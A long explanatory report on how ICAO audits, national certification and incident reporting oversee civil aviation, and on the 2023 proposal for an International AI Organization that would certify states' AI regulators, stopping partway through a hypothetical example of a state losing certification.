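# Aviation certification, ICAO and incident reporting as models for international AI oversight

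## How civil aviation is overseen and what AI proposals borrow from it

Civil aviation covers all flying outside the armed forces and other state services, from airliners to private planes. An airliner may have an American design, British engines, an Irish owner and an Indian crew, and may land in four countries in a week. National governments, rather than a world regulator, oversee civil aviation, to minimum standards they have agreed among themselves. Since 2023, researchers, officials and companies have proposed overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. Their proposals draw on three parts of the aviation system: an international body that audits states, regulators that approve each aircraft design before it enters service, and confidential reporting that lets people admit mistakes without punishment.

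### Who does what

The system is based on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention after the city where 52 states signed it in December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Each member has one vote in ICAO's Assembly, which elects a Council, currently made up of 36 states. The Council adopts ICAO's standards.

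National regulators turn those standards into law and apply them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and airlines, and inspects them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the whole European Union, while national authorities still license most airlines and pilots. Manufacturers and airlines must comply with the rules, and they do most of the testing, maintenance and training themselves.

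Countries usually keep accident investigation separate from regulation, because an investigator who also wrote the rules might have to find fault with their own work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them, and the FAA decides whether to act on its advice. Under Article 26 of the Convention (FCDO, 1953), the state where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident must open an inquiry. It must allow the state that registered the aircraft to send observers, and must send that state the findings.

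The June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787 shows how national authorities and ICAO divide the work of oversight. The aircraft lost power and crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, and 260 people died. The FAA had approved the aircraft's design, and Indian authorities had licensed the airline. India leads the inquiry, which was still open in July 2026 according to *Mixed Results* (2026), a summary of accident data by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO had no part in approving the design or licensing the airline, because it does not certify aircraft or airlines.

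ICAO says it cannot close a country's airspace at will, shut down routes or condemn an airline for poor safety. It compares itself to INTERPOL, which is not an international police force. Airlines must obey the national rules of the places where they fly, and ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of states.

The Convention's penalties are narrow. If two states disagree about what the Convention or its annexes require and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either may take it to the Council, whose decision they can appeal to a court or an arbitral tribunal. Article 87 then requires every state to keep an airline that refuses to conform out of its airspace, and Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a defaulting state. ICAO explains that both penalties belong to this dispute procedure, so a state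 does not incur them merely by having weak inspectors. Most of the pressure on states comes from the rules on recognising one another's certificates.

### Standards, differences and recognition

An ICAO standard is a technical specification that the Council considers necessary to apply uniformly for the safety or regularity of international flight. It may cover aircraft, runways, pilot training or procedures. ICAO also issues recommended practices, which it considers desirable but not necessary. Both appear in annexes to the Convention, and Article 37 lists the subjects they should cover, including air traffic rules, staff licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation.

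ICAO standards are less binding than the word "standard" suggests. In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states promise to collaborate towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity", which is weaker than a promise to comply. The Convention did not give its annexes the same force as the treaty itself, whereas the earlier Paris Convention of 1919 had made its technical annexes binding.

Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard without anyone's permission if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. The Council must then tell every other state.

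Article 33 of the Chicago Convention discourages states from falling below ICAO's minimum standards. Each aircraft on an international flight carries a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it, and its crew carry licences that the same state has issued or accepted. Other states must recognise these documents if the requirements behind them meet or exceed the ICAO minimum. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, for example, French officials accept Kenya's certificates instead of testing the aircraft and examining its pilots again, and Kenya does the same for French airliners in Nairobi. Without a rule like this, an airline would need separate approval from every country it flies to.

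If Kenya's requirements fell below the minimum, France would no longer have to accept the papers. A state may also file a difference because its own rule is stricter, and other states must then still accept its papers. Articles 39 and 40 of the FCDO text apply the same principle to individual aircraft. An aircraft that failed an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a full list of the ways it fell short with its certificate, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the states it enters.

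Recognition also has a weakness, because a French official can tell from a Kenyan certificate that Kenya approved an aircraft, but not how carefully Kenya checked it. In a letter to its members, ICAO (2022) described the system as "based on mutual trust and recognition" and reminded them of their duty to monitor foreign airlines in their territory. ICAO audits states largely to give that trust some basis, examining whether each national authority has the laws, inspectors and expertise to do its job.

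Under Article 41, a new airworthiness standard does not apply to an aircraft type whose maker submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. That delay is tolerable for aircraft, which stay in service for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a three-year exemption would cover several generations of models.

### The safety record, and who can claim it

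Flying has become much less deadly over the life of this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will be killed. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gave their worldwide results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
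| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk in the last period was about one thirty-ninth of the risk in the first.

In its latest report, from July 2026, ICAO's headline figure was 85 accidents to scheduled airliners above 5,700 kg in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, or from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, and most of the 2025 deaths were from the Ahmedabad crash.

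The accident rate has fallen over the longer term, though by less than a quick comparison suggests. ICAO's *2012 Safety Report* (2012) gave a rate of 4.2 for 2011, and its *2013 Safety Report* (2013) gave 3.2 for 2012. But the older series included aircraft down to 2,250 kg, as Flight Safety Foundation noted at the time, so those figures can't safely be compared with the 2025 rate. For the heavier aircraft alone, Flight Safety Foundation reported a rate of 2.8 in 2015 and a drop of a quarter in 2016, to about 2.1. The 2025 rate is no lower than that. The rate swung widely between 2016 and 2025, for example from 1.87 in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). *Accident rate virtually unchanged in 10 years* (Fredericks, 2011) reported an earlier plateau, relaying ICAO's finding that the rate had barely moved in the previous decade.

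Deaths per boarding kept falling in years when accidents per departure did not. This is probably partly because ICAO can count an event as an accident if someone is seriously hurt or the aircraft suffers major damage, even when everyone survives. Turbulence caused nearly three-quarters of the serious injuries in 2024. Fatal accidents show a clearer improvement. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. The claim that flying keeps getting safer is therefore strong for deaths but rather weak for accidents of all kinds over the past ten years.

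The causes of aviation's safety gains are harder to establish. Barnett and Reig Torra measured outcomes and did not test causes, but Barnett suggests a mixture of collision-avoidance systems and other new technology, extensive training, and rigorous work by bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Flight Safety Foundation's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* attributes the early fall in accidents partly to turbine engines, pressurised cabins and radar, which came to airliners from the air forces of the Second World War. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits regulation, safety culture and training, and also reports that in 2025 the newest generation of airliners had about a third of the fatal accident rate of the generation before it. Airbus has a commercial interest in that comparison because it sells new airliners, but the difference is large.

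In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the aviation professor James Higgins puts more weight on shared information. In 1997 US airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed to pool their data and not to compete on safety. They now look for warning signs in recordings of ordinary flights, whereas investigators once had to wait for a crash.

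The dates make it hard to single out any of these. The risk of death was already halving about every decade before the Safety Team existed and before ICAO began its universal audits of states in 1999. The steepest improvement in the table, nearly threefold, came between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. That fits the view that audits and shared data helped, but airlines were also buying better aircraft in those years.

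Differences in safety between countries make it hard to credit aviation's record to ICAO's standards in particular. The same minimum applies to all 193 members, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest group in 2018–2022. Differences in national regulators, fleet age, airports and money presumably account for much of that gap. An AI regime that copied one aviation institution could not count on getting the same results.

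### Why AI prompts the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) define it slightly more narrowly, as general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. They argue that domestic regulation will not be enough, because neither the models nor their harms stay in one country. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, but using one takes far less, so people almost anywhere can use a model built by a company in another country, over the internet or by downloading a copy. Private models might also be stolen. A pathogen designed with a model's help could be released on another continent, and a phishing campaign can reach victims in any country. A government whose citizens bear these risks therefore depends on how well another government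 supervises the developer, much as France depends on Kenya's inspectors when a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris.

The comparison with aviation is limited because officials can check an airliner's papers when it lands, whereas a downloaded model passes no such checkpoint. Trager and colleagues propose creating one through trade, with states refusing to import goods that incorporate AI from countries without certified oversight.

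The three arrangements that AI proposals borrow from aviation solve different problems. Audits of states address the problem that each government has to rely on inspections it did not carry out and cannot see. In the AI version, an international organization would certify that a country's laws and regulator meet an agreed standard, and that regulator would oversee individual companies and models.

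In type certification, a regulator must approve an aircraft design before any aircraft of that type carries passengers. A flaw in the design recurs in every aircraft of the type, passengers cannot judge the design for themselves, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in launching early. An AI regulator would examine a model before its release for much the same reason, since every copy of a model shares its faults.

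No-blame reporting is meant to uncover mistakes that people would otherwise keep to themselves. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects in time may be the only person who knows how close it came, and has good reason to stay quiet if reporting it could mean losing their licence. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA runs for the FAA, offers people who report confidentiality and some protection from penalties, though not for deliberate violations or crimes. Higgins imagines a button on every AI product that would send reports of unsafe output both to the company and to a shared body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. This button would mostly collect complaints from users, who have little to fear from reporting. An engineer at an AI company who has seen something go wrong and worries about being sued or losing their job is in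 a position closer to the pilot's.

In aviation, ICAO audits, certification and incident reporting all depend on national regulators. ICAO can audit a state only if the state has laws and inspectors to audit, certification requires someone with the authority to refuse approval of a design, and a promise not to punish people who report incidents means little if nobody could punish them anyway. Trager and colleagues therefore recommend, among other things, helping states build their own AI regulators.

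## ICAO's audits of states and the flight restrictions that give them force

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 to check how well governments oversee aviation. ICAO says that by January 2025 the programme had covered 187 of its 193 member states, and that those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO cannot ground airlines over what its auditors find, so the penalties come from countries that control access to large markets, chiefly the United States and the members of the European Union.

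### From 790 questions to one score

ICAO divides a state's safety oversight work into eight "critical elements". Elements 1 to 5 cover what a state has to set up, and elements 6 to 8 cover how it puts that into practice. The table gives the world average score for each element, in per cent, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
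|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that lets the regulator inspect and enforce | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
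| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections after approval | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Getting problems fixed, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", 790 in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight audit areas, such as personnel licensing, airworthiness or accident investigation. Before the visit, the state describes its aviation activity on an ICAO website, and ICAO uses this to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. The auditors then ask for evidence on each question. If they can't get enough, they mark the answer "not satisfactory" and issue a finding.

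The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, for example because it does not design or build aircraft. If the auditors accept its answers to 455 of the remaining 700, it scores 455 ÷ 700, or 65%, and has 245 findings to correct. If it then corrects 35 of these to ICAO's satisfaction, its score rises to 490 ÷ 700, or 70%.

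Every question counts equally in this formula. The score would rise by the same five points whether the 35 corrections concerned out-of-date manuals or untrained inspectors. Two countries that score 65% may therefore pose quite different risks. ICAO partly addresses this by calculating separate scores for elements 6 to 8 and for a set of priority questions that bear heavily on operational safety.

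ICAO closes a finding only after it has verified evidence that the state has fixed the problem. It can check laws and written procedures from its headquarters in Montreal, but checking actual practice usually requires another visit, called a validation mission. ICAO can also demand information between audits, and a state that fails to answer properly risks a new finding.

### Better laws than inspections

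Across the 159 states with enough data, the average score rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. Elements 1 to 5, which cover setting up an oversight system, gained 9.6 points on average, while elements 6 to 8 gained only about 3.7. The gap is clearest in Western and Central Africa, which scored 82.6% for legislation in 2024 but only 35.7% for resolving safety issues. ICAO's European and North Atlantic region scored 84.5% and 70.5%.

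This is probably because a state can adapt another country's aviation law fairly quickly, but training inspectors takes years, and using them against a national airline takes political courage. An international body that audited AI oversight should expect the same pattern, with states passing laws well before they have people who can examine a model. Accident investigation scored lowest of the audit areas, at 56.1%. ICAO found that many states lack the laws, staff and money for it.

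One third of ICAO's members also struggle to set up procedures for promptly amending their aviation laws and rules when international standards change.

The audits are infrequent. The head of Thailand's aviation regulator, quoted in Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025), said ICAO assesses around 12 to 20 countries a year. At that pace, auditing all 193 members once would take between 10 and 16 years. ICAO chooses states partly by risk, so one with poor results or heavy traffic should be audited sooner. But states can also ask for delays, and ICAO postponed ten visits and other activities at their request between 2022 and 2024.

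Money is part of the explanation. According to ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, the programme had unstable funding and relied heavily on consultants and on staff lent by other organisations. Three of the eight audit areas had no dedicated officer for standards and procedures.

### The red flag

Auditors can raise an urgent problem before the final score is ready. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets the holder of an approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might have issued airlines operating certificates without checking whether they qualified.

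ICAO gives the technical details to the state's regulator and to every other member, so each can decide whether to act. The public sees a red flag beside the country's name on ICAO's website. ICAO cautions that the flag does not mean a particular airline is unsafe, because its auditors have not examined the airline. It advises travellers to consult their own government.

ICAO gradually persuaded its members to allow publication of audit results. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that all members had agreed by mid-2008 to post something from their audits, but each chose between a one-page chart and the full report. The unabridged version stayed confidential, though officials of other states could read it.

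### How the United States and the European Union add penalties

The United States was rating foreign regulators before ICAO began its universal audits. The FAA set up its International Aviation Safety Assessment in 1992. Two-thirds of the authorities it first examined fell short of their obligations, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a notice proposing changes to the scheme. The scheme's legal basis is Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, which requires scheduled international airlines to get permission from each state they fly to, so a state can refuse permission or attach conditions to it.

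The process usually starts when a foreign airline asks the US Department of Transportation for a permit. The Department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator is competent, and the FAA normally sends a small team, including inspectors and an aviation lawyer, to spend about a week with that regulator. According to the FAA's general guide, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the team uses ICAO's eight critical elements but checks only the standards for personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. If the team finds problems, the regulator can present corrections in final discussions.

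The FAA then rates the country Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards, or Category 2 if it failed on at least one critical element. This rating is cruder than ICAO's score, but officials can act on it because it separates passes from failures. ICAO's score has no pass mark, so states with 65% and 75% are both members with findings to correct.

Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 2 country's airline that already flies to the United States may continue at its current level under closer surveillance but may not expand. An airline that does not yet fly there may not start unless it hires an aircraft and crew from an airline with acceptable oversight. It also cannot begin a codeshare, in which a US airline sells seats on the foreign airline's flights under the US airline's flight numbers.

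These restrictions penalize airlines for their government's failings. A well-run airline loses business because its regulator has too few inspectors, which seems harsh but gives the airline a reason to lobby for a better regulator. The rating covers only flights to and from the United States and codeshares with US airlines, so it does much less for other passengers, and a poorly supervised airline can keep flying at home.

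The FAA's April 2025 list of ratings, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, had only four entries in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the Eastern Caribbean authority, a shared regulator for six small island states. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines have, or want, a link to the US market, and it drops countries after four years of inactivity, so the short list does not mean that nearly all the world's regulators meet the standard. In its 2024 notice, the FAA explained that a rating becomes unreliable without regular contact with the regulator, and proposed cutting the four years to two.

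Since 2006 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has published a blacklist of airlines called the EU Air Safety List. It acts on the advice of a committee of national experts, which normally meets two or three times a year. The Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has certified, and a full ban stops existing flights as well as new ones.

After the June 2026 update, the list contained 154 airlines, and for most of them the Commission blamed the national regulator rather than the airline alone. Of the 154, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to the Commission's press release, which Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reproduced. Another 22 were Russian, and six were individual airlines from other countries, as Oslobođenje's *Evropska unija ažurirala listu sigurnosti, 154 aviokompanije imaju zabranu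 letenja* (2026) reported.

The list also affects bookings. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) summarises a survey in which only 8% of Europeans said they would go ahead and book with a listed airline. But only 12% check the list before they fly, so the ban surely matters more than the warning to passengers. In the same update, the Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list, citing the country's progress on oversight over 20 years. A ban can evidently last a long time before a country fixes its oversight.

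### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand went through both the ICAO and the FAA procedures. In January 2015 ICAO audited Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation and found 33 significant safety concerns, by Thai officials' count, mainly about how the department certified airlines. Thailand scored 33.53%, according to the regulator's figures in Asian Aviation. The department missed a deadline to fix the problems, according to The Nation's *ICAO's lifting of red flag a significant turning point for Thailand* (2017), and ICAO red-flagged Thailand on 18 June.

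The FAA made its own reassessment in July 2015 and also found that Thailand did not meet the standards. After further discussions, it announced a Category 2 rating on 1 December, according to Phuketwan's *US Federal Aviation Administration Revises Thailand's Air Safety Rating* (2015). Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States a few weeks earlier, as ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* (2015) noted. The downgrade therefore did not end any of the airline's existing US flights, but it prevented the airline from resuming service.

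Thailand replaced its regulator with the new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) in October 2015. With help from British, French, Japanese and EU experts, CAAT made the country's airlines reapply for their operating certificates. ICAO sent a validation mission from 20 to 27 September 2017. By then 11 airlines had new certificates, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017), while others were still waiting. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October.

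Thailand's overall score at that point was only 41.11%. ICAO could lift the flag because Thailand had dealt with the urgent concerns, although well over half of the applicable questions still lacked a satisfactory answer. The score reached 65.83% in May 2019 after more corrections. In January 2022 it dropped from 66.08% to 61.60% because ICAO changed the questions.

The US rating took much longer to recover. The FAA began another reassessment in November 2024 and listed 36 findings. It held its final assessment from 10 to 12 March 2025 and restored Category 1 on 22 April, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). ICAO had removed its flag seven and a half years earlier. A state can therefore satisfy ICAO and still have an important market closed to its airlines.

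The downgrade also had effects outside the United States. According to Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Thailand’s Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*, South Korea and Japan also use the FAA's ratings, and Thai airlines could expect to add flights there after the upgrade. Those routes may well have mattered more to Thailand than the American ones, because Thai Airways had already left the US market.

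ICAO returned for a full audit from 27 August to 8 September 2025, and Thailand scored 88.03%, above ICAO's target of 85% by 2026. CAAT's *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026) describes how staff assembled a folder of evidence for each protocol question, highlighted the passages that answered it, translated key documents into English and rehearsed in mock interviews. During the audit, a command centre handled the auditors' requests.

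Thailand's rehearsing for the audit doesn't make its score false. ICAO's auditors also visited companies, and Thailand had rebuilt its regulator over ten years. But a state with equally good inspectors and worse filing would probably have scored lower. An AI developer's home regulator could rehearse in the same way, so auditors would need to watch real inspections as well as read about them.

### Whether the audits make flying safer

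Thailand's case shows that flags and downgrades can make a government reform its regulator, but not that fewer people die as a result. ICAO offers two pieces of evidence on the effect of its audits, and neither has a comparison group.

ICAO first compares actual fatal accidents with a projection, which applies the lowest fatal accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. Since the audits began, there have been fewer fatal accidents than projected. However, the gap reflects every improvement after 1999, whatever its cause, and ICAO itself lists technology and other oversight measures among the contributing factors.

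ICAO's other evidence is the change in scores among states it audited more than once in ten years. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The net result was an average gain of 4.94 points. ICAO reads this as a sign that the programme works, but 44% of the repeat audits produced lower scores. The average gain is also about the size of the drop in Thailand's score caused by a change of questions alone. If newer editions of the questions are generally harder, the true improvement may be larger than it looks, but we can't tell from these figures.

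The FAA likewise reports "tangible improvements" in oversight worldwide since its programme began, but its guide does not include numbers. A more convincing study would compare airlines from countries just below the Category 1 threshold with airlines from similar countries just above it. Even this would be difficult, because fatal airliner accidents are now so rare that a researcher would need many years of data or have to rely on lesser incidents, which weak regulators are likely to under-report.

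The case for the audits therefore rests mostly on plausible reasoning. Audits backed by market access give governments a reason to have competent regulators, and competent regulators should catch more problems. There is decent evidence that the audits give governments this incentive, but much less that they reduce accidents.

### Russia in 2022

Thailand wanted access to foreign markets and had no serious quarrel with the states that restricted its flights. Russia in 2022 was a much harder case. Its airlines were flying hundreds of Boeing and Airbus jets owned by foreign leasing companies, and many of the jets were registered in Bermuda or Ireland. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions forced Western lessors to end the leases. Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the jets on its register because it could no longer supervise them properly.

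In March 2022 Russia passed a law that allowed its airlines to add foreign-registered jets to the Russian register and keep flying them. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state, and the foreign states had not removed these jets from their registers. Russia was therefore issuing safety certificates for jets that were still another state's responsibility under the Convention.

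ICAO responded by declaring a significant safety concern about Russia in June 2022. That autumn its Assembly voted Russia off the Council, where it had long held a seat. These were serious rebukes by ICAO's standards, but they did not get the aircraft back to their owners or stop the aircraft from flying within Russia.

The market penalties had little practical effect on Russia. The FAA lowered the country to Category 2 in April 2022 for failing to meet ICAO standards, but AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* noted that there were no regularly scheduled flights between Russia and the United States by then. The EU put Russian airlines on its Air Safety List the same month, when sanctions had already closed EU airspace to them. Russia was still in Category 2 in April 2025, and its airlines were still on the EU list in June 2026.

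ICAO's warning gave other countries grounds to question Russian certificates. But Russia has a large domestic market, and its government had decided that keeping the jets was worth the consequences. The threat of exclusion works best on states that need foreign customers and still have them. This is a problem for AI oversight, because the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have the largest domestic markets and could most easily do without other countries' approval.

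### Military and other state aircraft

Russia broke rules that applied to it, but some aircraft are outside ICAO's rules. Under Article 3, the Chicago Convention applies to civil aircraft but not to "state aircraft", which include those used in military, customs and police services. Each state decides how safe its fighters, military transports and armed drones must be, and ICAO's auditors do not score how it checks them.

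Under Article 3, a state aircraft still needs another country's permission to fly over it or land there, and governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their state aircraft. Military pilots therefore cannot ignore airliners when they cross an airline route, even though ICAO does not audit their training.

The exclusion depends on an aircraft's use, not its design. The same model of jet can carry tourists for an airline or soldiers for an air force, and only the airline's flights come under the Convention. This works because an aircraft generally does one job at a time. Copies of a single AI model can serve a hospital and an army at the same time, so a regulator could examine the model for its civilian customers and still have no authority over the military copies. The International AI Organization (IAIO), proposed in 2023 to certify how states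 oversee AI, would likewise cover only civilian uses.

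## The 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization that certifies states

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would do for AI roughly what ICAO's auditors do for aviation. It would certify that a state supervises its AI developers to an agreed standard, and certified states would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. No government has created it. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies. This report covers the IAIO because it closely follows aviation's oversight of states.

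Most of its twelve authors worked at universities and research institutes, including Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Columbia and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two worked at Microsoft, which would be subject to any such regime, though the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views. The authors wrote shortly before the first global AI safety summit and wanted governments there to agree on milestones. They thought states could settle the organisation's structure within six months, noting that the Chicago Convention had taken about a month to negotiate, but governments did not take up the plan.

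The IAIO would deal only with civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems a state develops under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, because companies were ahead of governments. In 2022 US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also thought arms control would take much longer to negotiate. But elsewhere they say the boundary depends on how people use the technology. A commercial model that an army licenses is civilian under the first definition and military under the second, so the founders of an IAIO would have to choose one definition.

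### Why it would certify states

In the IAIO scheme, national regulators would examine the companies and the IAIO would assess the regulators. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" that limits how much technical information reaches the international body. An international inspector who examined frontier models directly might learn training methods that rival companies and governments would want. The arrangement would also let each state meet the standard through its own laws, and a national regulator could respond to a violation faster than an international one.

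The 2023 proposal draws on ICAO's audits of states and the practice of shutting a failing state's airlines out of foreign markets. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, also audits its members, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. Even a ship from a compliant state may face delays and costly inspections if it has dealings with a non-compliant state's ports. The penalty therefore also affects a failing state's trading partners, as it would under the International AI Organization (IAIO).

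The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, checks a country's laws and also grades whether the authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on public "black" and "grey" lists. The IAIO would probably grade outcomes in a similar way. This would be a useful addition to ICAO's method, since ICAO's scores show that states are better at passing aviation laws than at enforcing them.

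Trager and colleagues cite two trends as signs that such regimes work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously, and the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The accident figures do not separate ICAO's contribution from that of better aircraft. The FATF figures measure compliance, and Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

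### Three domestic licences

To earn a certificate, a state would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch one version of the standard, in which the state licenses frontier models, the firms that train them and the data centres used for training. They measure training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
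|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations | The developer describes its training plan, data and hardware in advance; the developer or a third party evaluates the risks; the regulator controls access, copying and modification |
| AI firm | An amount of computing power, left open | Secure systems, a record of compliance, and adherence to guidance on sharing models |
| Data centre | More than 1,000 specialised chips | No service to unlicensed firms or projects; accounts of all chips bought; protection against theft; reports on customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses |

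The licences would support one another. A firm without a licence could not legally rent a large data centre, and the regulator could compare a developer's account of its training with the data centre's account. Reports from several data centres might also expose a developer that had split one training run among them to avoid attention.

The two example thresholds fit together fairly well. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. With 1,000 of these chips, a developer would reach the model threshold after

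10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

So a data centre just small enough to escape a licence would need about a month to train a model that required one.

A small country might struggle to staff a regulator that could do all this, so the IAIO would offer to monitor firms on a state's behalf. The state would keep the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company, since a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues also want new liability laws alongside the licences, because people harmed by AI may find it hard even to establish a right to sue under existing US law.

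### How trade restrictions would enforce the standard

Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. In the broadest version, any AI that a company used to develop a product would have to come from a certified state. This goes well beyond aviation, where the FAA restricts a country's airlines but not the goods of companies that use those airlines.

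Certified states could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified ones. They might coordinate as members of existing export-control groups for weapons technology do. Those members share information about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot simply try the next.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes between a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong form, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Aviation mostly uses the basic form, since the FAA and the European Commission decide for themselves whether to restrict foreign airlines.

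Suppose the IAIO has ten members, and each would lose $1 billion a year by cutting off AI trade with an uncertified state. In the basic form, a member that keeps trading avoids that loss and leaves the other nine to apply the pressure. Every member has the same incentive, so there may never be any pressure. This is a collective-action problem, in which all the members would gain from enforcement but each does better by leaving it to the others.

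In the strong form, the ban is already law, and a member that repeals it risks its own certificate. If access to the other nine markets is worth $20 billion a year, a member that gives it up to save $1 billion loses far more than it gains. Members who want to spare the offender must organise a change to the rules, so the difficulty of getting states to act together now helps enforcement.

The strong form is also more fragile if a very large market leaves. Suppose one member accounts for $15 billion of that $20 billion. If it gives up its certificate, the rules require each remaining member to cut off $15 billion of trade to keep $5 billion. Most would rather weaken the rules or leave as well. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's exit could set off a cascade that reduces the strong agreement to the basic one or ends it. They also expect the strong form to need more political will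 at the start, though they say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

The bans would have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreements let states restrict trade to protect life or national security, if the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A panel might ask how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that effective controls would probably pass, partly because they would follow an international standard. A ban on every product whose maker had used an uncertified model would be the hardest to defend, because banning the model itself is an obvious milder measure.

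### How a state could lose its certificate

The proposal does not specify how a certificate would be withdrawn, but its rules are detailed enough to work through an imaginary case. Arland is a certified state with good AI laws and one successful AI company. IAIO assessors notice that a licensed data centre in Arland reported a two-month training run on 20,000 chips. The same calculation as before gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly forty times the example threshold. Arland's regulator never licensed the resulting model and did nothing when the company released it.

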